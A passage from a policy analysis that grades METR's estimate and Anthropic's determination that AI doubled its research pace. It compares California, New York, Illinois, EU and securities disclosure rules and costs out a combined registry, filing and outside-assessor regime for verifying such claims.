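Cotra thought so on 6 November, four days before Anthropic's declaration, and called METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra had not taken part in the assessment or seen the unredacted version.

The argument has a gap because METR did not use the baseline in Anthropic's policy. METR compared the current pace with an earlier average, but the policy requires a comparison with the company's fastest rate without significant help from AI. METR also noted that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. If the company's fastest qualifying period was 20% faster than METR's average, a factor of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. But if AI was already helping significantly during METR's baseline period, the correct comparison may be with an earlier, slower period, and the factor would rise.

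Cotra's conclusion is still reasonable. METR's central estimate was a factor of about 2, most of its team thought a doubling likely, and Anthropic reached the same conclusion within days. But METR's published figures don't establish the conclusion on their own, because they are also consistent with a factor well below 2.

Other readers disagreed more about how surprising the doubling was. Mowshowitz wrote that it had seemed obvious, and that people who were shocked should ask why they had expected less. Mowshowitz says the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report. Lorica considers the central finding significant despite its limitations, but points out that regulators would still have to decide what counts as AI-driven self-improvement.

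### Grading the case

METR's estimate and Anthropic's determination should be graded separately, because METR did not make the final decision and Anthropic did not publish the analysis behind it.

| Question | METR's estimate, 5 November | Anthropic's determination, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Was the claim precise? | Mostly. It has a baseline, a date and a range, but "well-specified tasks" is a loose category | No. It gives no speed-up factor, future model or date |
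| Did anyone fix the test in advance? | No public plan | Partly. The wording dates from July, but there was no decision rule |
| Were the data complete? | Partly. The range was wide, but Anthropic could refuse requests and measured the scores | Outsiders can't tell |
| Can others repeat the analysis? | Only roughly, and only for the index | No |
| Is the cause established? | Partly. METR ruled out growth in training compute, but AI's share is a guess | No, though the policy requires only that AI's role be plausible |
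| Was the assessor independent? | Largely | No. Anthropic judged itself |

Anthropic's determination gets worse grades than METR's estimate, even though Anthropic had more information. How much this matters depends on the verdict. A company that wrongly denies meeting its threshold may go without precautions it needs, which is worse than taking on work and scrutiny it could have put off. The weak evidence published in November is therefore less worrying than the August statement, where Anthropic withheld its doubts about a verdict of "not yet". But Anthropic was about to sell shares, so a verdict of "met" needs checking too.

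The lack of a public plan matters less because METR published the full range of results, from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers can see that 1.9 is near the middle, so METR did not simply choose the most striking result. They can't check the 80% figure the same way because it is a subjective estimate, and another team with the same evidence might have settled on 50%.

METR appears to have been independent in most respects. It controlled its methods and conclusions, and took no payment beyond free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. It had less independence in a review it published 16 days earlier. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of their text.

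Anthropic used neither power in the October review. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but didn't change their conclusions, and readers got METR's full reasoning. However, the reviewers had worked only from the company's internal risk report, so there was probably less for Anthropic to remove. For the November assessment, METR saw far more evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that mattered, so readers got only part of METR's reasoning.

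## Which disclosure rules are feasible

METR could tell readers that Anthropic had withheld evidence, but it couldn't make the company release any. A law could require disclosure. Three American states and the European Union have already passed rules for frontier AI companies, though mostly to address other dangers.

### What the law requires at the end of 2026

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reprints, puts its main duties on companies that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

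The definition of catastrophic risk covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. A model must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. A doubling of the pace of research isn't such an incident, though it could make all of these incidents more likely. A company could therefore argue that its assessment of a research threshold doesn't belong in the summary.

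SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic's August statement that the speed-up was below a factor of 2 would probably be allowed, because it matched the company's best guess.

California has no mechanism for checking that companies follow their frameworks. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026, the Midas Project, an AI safety group, alleged within a day that the company had broken SB 53. The policy writer Dean Ball points out in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that no trusted institution could settle the question, so people argued about it online.

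New York's RAISE Act repeats most of SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The bill (New York State Senate, 2026) creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can add reporting or publication requirements that serve safety and transparency. The office could probably use this power to request data on research automation without a new law.

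Illinois went further in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that large developers there will need an annual audit by an independent third party from 2028 and must publish a redacted copy. A draft of California's SB 53 included similar audits from 2030, according to a State Assembly analysis, but the final law has none. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a broader shift from disclosure to verification. However, the Illinois auditor checks compliance with the law, so it could confirm that a company followed its procedure for assessing a threshold without deciding whether the company's conclusion was correct.

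The EU comes closest to covering research automation by name. The code of practice for its AI Act, published in July 2025, lists AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI among the possible sources of a loss of control. Companies can choose not to sign the code, but they must then show in another way that they comply with the Act. The Act's duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, so they may not cover a model that only the company's own researchers use.

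Securities law applies once a company sells shares to the public. Investors who buy in the offering can sue over a materially false statement in the registration documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. US law protects many forecasts that come with proper warnings, but not those in an initial public offering. Anthropic's November forecast about its threshold therefore lacked this protection, though the same forecast could have it in a later quarterly report.

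| Law | Is research automation covered? | Who receives the information | Does anyone check it? | Maximum cost of a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Only as far as it creates a catastrophic risk | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for internal use | No required audit | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same, but the state can add reporting rules | The public; the new office for internal use | No required audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
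| Illinois, SB 315, from 2027 | The same as in California | The public; the emergency management agency for internal use | Yearly outside audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million, for a document that breaks the rules |
| EU AI Act and code | Yes, as a source of loss of control | The EU's AI Office; the public gets summaries in some cases | The AI Office can test models; the code also calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
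| US securities law | Only if it matters to investors | The public | Regulators review filings; accountants audit the finances, not claims about research | Investors' losses, which can run to billions |

For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the European maximum is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's penalty for one violation.

### Four proposals

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made the most specific proposal in August 2026. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would adapt the reports that listed companies file with the US securities regulator. Every quarter, a developer would tell the federal government what share of its compute goes to autonomous AI work in each broad category of research, and how much of the output people review. The developer would also report any major change within four business days. Figures that a company can only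 estimate, such as how many hours of human work its AI replaced, would be supplementary.

The filings would stay confidential, except for summaries about safety, evaluation and oversight. Officials could send examiners to inspect the underlying records. A company would face penalties for knowingly false statements or missing records, but not for disclosing unflattering facts or correcting its own mistake in good faith. Exempting these disclosures and corrections is sensible, because a company that expects to be punished for a high number has a reason to measure badly.

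An examiner can compare ARI's main measure with compute logs, but the measure covers only how much work AI does. The filing would also need the index data to show whether progress has sped up.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, makes 23 recommendations for managing automated AI research. It wants companies to share information on trends and risks voluntarily, and Congress to require them to be transparent about how they manage those risks. It also wants a data centre built so that outsiders can verify what runs in it, and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models.

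IFP would make any slowdown conditional on a company exceeding a threshold, set by the government, for automated research likely to pose severe risks. The company would then have incentives to move chips and staff to applications of existing AI or to safety research. The plan depends on somebody correctly measuring whether companies have exceeded the threshold, so transparency has to come first.

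*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and wider measures to pace the frontier. The speed limit is a waiting period before a new frontier model may help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait.

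The length of the wait determines what an outsider can check before the model starts speeding up research. Two assessors could re-run the company's analysis of existing data within 14 days. A retest on new tasks takes about three months, so it would barely fit into even the longest wait Amodei suggests.

The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an earlier Anthropic proposal that would require risk reports at least every six months, impose civil penalties for false statements, and have evaluators rated and assigned to companies. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and supports passages in which Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply.

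Ball would have private organisations verify that companies keep their own promises, under federal rather than state oversight because the questions concern the whole country. The proposal is modelled on financial auditing, which Ball estimates costs listed companies less than 0.10% of revenue on average. Verification might not need a new law, since an insurer could make it a condition of covering an AI company. Ball discloses a small stake in a start-up that works on AI insurance.

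ARI and Ball disagree mainly about who should check first. ARI wants to start with government examiners, because no healthy market of private verifiers exists, and let private firms take over some of the work later. Ball thinks governments struggle to hire experts and buy technology. Both are right about the shortage of qualified assessors, and the same few organisations now do most of the outside assessment. Starting with government examiners looks safer for checking claims about research automation, because they can demand records from a company that would rather not hire a verifier.

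### Objections

Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", the charge that a leading company is using regulation to protect itself from competitors. Amodei (2026) had already acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic's support for regulation attracts this accusation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a different objection. Karpf agrees that regulation can change what the market rewards, but questions whether the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow.

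The accusation of regulatory capture fits a mandatory delay better than a disclosure rule. A delay for all companies could preserve their current ranking, with Anthropic near the front. A disclosure rule would help a leading company less, because it has the most to reveal. Companies could still shape the definitions to suit their own records, so the regulator should choose the measures after hearing from them.

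Smaller firms may struggle with the cost, which is why the state laws apply most duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million. But this also exempts a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but has no revenue. ARI would instead cover developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It keeps the limit of 10^26 operations, but warns that more efficient models may match today's frontier with less compute. A model that automates research could then fall outside the rules, so the regulator would have to keep adjusting the limit or replace it with a test of capabilities.

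Others object to separate state rules. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed its law even though the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers. According to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), the state will also require regular summaries on internal use, so a large developer will have to send similar documents to three state offices. One shared form would remove most of the extra work. ARI would let developers meet a state duty by complying with a federal rule, if the state duty covers the same conduct and is no stricter than the federal rule.

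Ball objects more broadly that officials don't know enough to write good safety standards and might make current practice worse. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. These arguments apply to rules about how companies do research, but not to requirements that they report what happened. Ball also warns that verification could become a box-ticking exercise, and so could disclosure. A company can fill in every field of a quarterly form without giving readers enough information to tell whether AI caused the speed-up.

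### Five regimes compared

| Regime | What it can verify | Delay | Cost | Leakage of secrets | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company self-report | Very little, because readers get conclusions without the data | Days or weeks, since nobody else has to approve it | Low, because the company does the analysis anyway | Low, because the company decides what to omit | Easy. It can choose the baseline, wording and date after seeing the results |
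| Public registry | That the plan came before the result, but not that the data are true | Months, because the plan has to wait for new data | Low. Each entry is a few pages | Low if the company seals scores and files on fixed dates | Moderate. It can still pick a favourable plan, but can't switch later |
| Confidential filing with a government body | Whatever officials examine. Without examiners, only that the company gave a figure | Up to about three months, or days for a major change | Moderate, because staff collect the data every quarter | Moderate. A second copy exists, and thieves would know where | Moderate. False figures bring penalties, but the company does the measuring |
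| Embedded outside assessors | Much of the claim, because they can compare records and question staff | Weeks or months, since the company reviews the report for secrets | High. Experts work there full time | High. They learn methods that a rival could use | Hard to sustain, though the company can refuse requests and redact findings |
| Independent re-runs | Whether an analysis or test result holds up, but not why progress sped up | Days for an analysis, three months for a retest, a year for a full repeat | Low for an analysis, high for new tests | Moderate. Assessors need models and scores, but few research methods | Hard if the assessor picks the tasks, easy if the company does |

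A government filing looks weak in this table mainly because California's version is weak. The same filing would be far more useful if an examiner could request the compute log behind a figure. Embedded assessors can verify the most, but they may come to share the company's view. Re-runs help with this problem because outsiders can do them.

No single disclosure regime covers all three conditions of Anthropic's acceleration test. A registry and a re-run can establish the pace of progress, but only assessors with inside access can establish its cause and likely trend. A combined regime can be fairly cheap if its expensive parts are small.

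### One company over one year

The following example shows a year under the combined regime for the invented company that registered a plan on 11 January 2027 to test whether its pace had doubled.

| Date | What the company or the assessors do | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | The company files its test, decision rule and forecast | The public, except for benchmark names and unreleased scores, which go to the assessors |
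| 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January 2028 | It reports compute by purpose, the share that agents use autonomously, staff numbers, how much AI work people review, and the latest hash of its log | The government office and the assessors; the public gets a summary on oversight |
| Within four business days of a major change | It sends a notice explaining what changed | The government office and the assessors |
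| 30 June 2027 | It freezes the data and publishes a hash of the file | The public gets the hash, the assessors the file |
| July and August 2027 | The assessors re-run the analysis and check random samples of logs and invoices | The assessors |
| 31 August 2027 | The company publishes its verdict, range and further analyses. The assessors publish their own opinion and list what the company refused or redacted | The public |
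| September to November 2027 | The assessors retest the model that staff use | The public gets the conclusion in December |
| When each model comes out, or by 30 June 2028 | The company releases the remaining scores and opens the sealed parts of its plan | The public |

A second entry in July starts the same cycle for the other half of the year. Throughout, two embedded assessors can read transcripts, experiment records and compute logs on the company's premises, and interview staff about how particular advances were made. They publish their view of what caused those advances, even if they can't publish the evidence.

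The notice of a major change informs the office of changes made between quarterly filings. Suppose the company lets agents start experiments without human approval on 3 May. The office would hear by 7 May. With quarterly filings alone, it would hear on 15 July, ten weeks later. "Major" needs a definition, such as any new permission for agents to act without approval, or a rise of ten percentage points in their share of research compute.

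If the company misses the 31 August deadline, the registry marks the entry as overdue the next day and contacts the person responsible. Nothing else happens for two weeks, because many late reports in medicine seem to come from confusion rather than concealment. From 15 September until it files, the company has to take the precautions that apply past the threshold. It can't advertise this as a finding that it has crossed the threshold, because no test supports that finding.

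A company that wants to look as if it has crossed the threshold might accept those terms, so it also pays a fine of 0.01% of its yearly revenue for each day of delay. That is $50,000 a day for a company with yearly revenue of $500 million and $5 million a day for one with $50 billion. Days of delay caused by the assessors don't count.

The table below gives a rough estimate of staff time in a normal year, with two verdicts. The estimate excludes the cost of chips and assumes that the company already keeps the necessary logs.

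| Task | Company hours | Outside hours | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two registry entries | 120 | 140 | 60 hours to write each, and 70 to compare each plan with its report |
| Four filings and two change notices | 540 | 180 | The company needs 120 hours per filing and 30 per notice; officials need 40 and 10 |
| Two re-analyses with samples | 80 | 200 | 40 hours of outside work for each re-analysis and 60 for samples from logs and invoices |
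| Two embedded assessors | 400 | 4,000 | Full time for 50 weeks, each taking up four hours of staff time a week |
| One retest with 24 tasks | 200 | 4,550 | 40 hours to write each task and for each of 48 human attempts; four to grade each of 168 results; 1,000 to run the test |
| Redacting three reports | 120 | 0 | 40 hours each |
| Total | 1,460 | 9,070 | |

The work totals 10,530 hours, a little over five person-years, and the company's own staff do only about a seventh of it. At $250 an hour, it would cost about $2.6 million. That is 0.005% of $50 billion in revenue, but about 0.5% for a company with revenue of $500 million, and this higher share is several times the average Ball gives for financial audits.

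The smallest covered companies could skip the embedded assessors and the retest unless a filing raised concerns. The remaining work would take 1,340 hours and cost about $335,000, or 0.07% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. The hours per task are guesses, but even if every task took twice as long, the cost would be less than 0.2% of revenue. Cost is therefore a weak objection to requiring filings and re-analyses, though it is a stronger objection to putting full-time assessors in every company.

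### What can start now, and who has to take part

A company could start much of this voluntarily in January 2027. It doesn't need permission to register a plan, publish hashes, record internal deployment dates or let an assessor re-run its analysis. Anthropic and OpenAI have already let in outside assessors on limited terms. Competitors could also agree on one format for the data file, which would make their claims easier to compare.

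Only a law can impose fines, give examiners a right to records, assign assessors against a company's wishes, and exempt filings from public records requests. California and New York already exempt internal-use reports. New York's office could probably require the quarterly figures under its existing power to make rules, but fines that grow with revenue would need new legislation.

If only some companies report, the public learns least about those that don't, one of which may be progressing fastest. Industry totals can also reveal secrets when few companies report. If only two do, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get its rival's. The government office should therefore publish no totals until at least four or five companies report, though even then a few of them could pool their figures to work out the rest. Governments could encourage more companies to report by buying AI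 only from those that do.

Countries face a similar problem, but disclosure is an easier first step for them than a slowdown. Five person-years of work won't make a country lose its lead, provided the filings don't leak, but a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days might if developers elsewhere keep going. IFP suggests using the existing talks between the United States and China to develop guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. Until those exist, an American regulator could know the pace of research at American companies fairly well, but would have to estimate the pace at Chinese companies from public models and intelligence.
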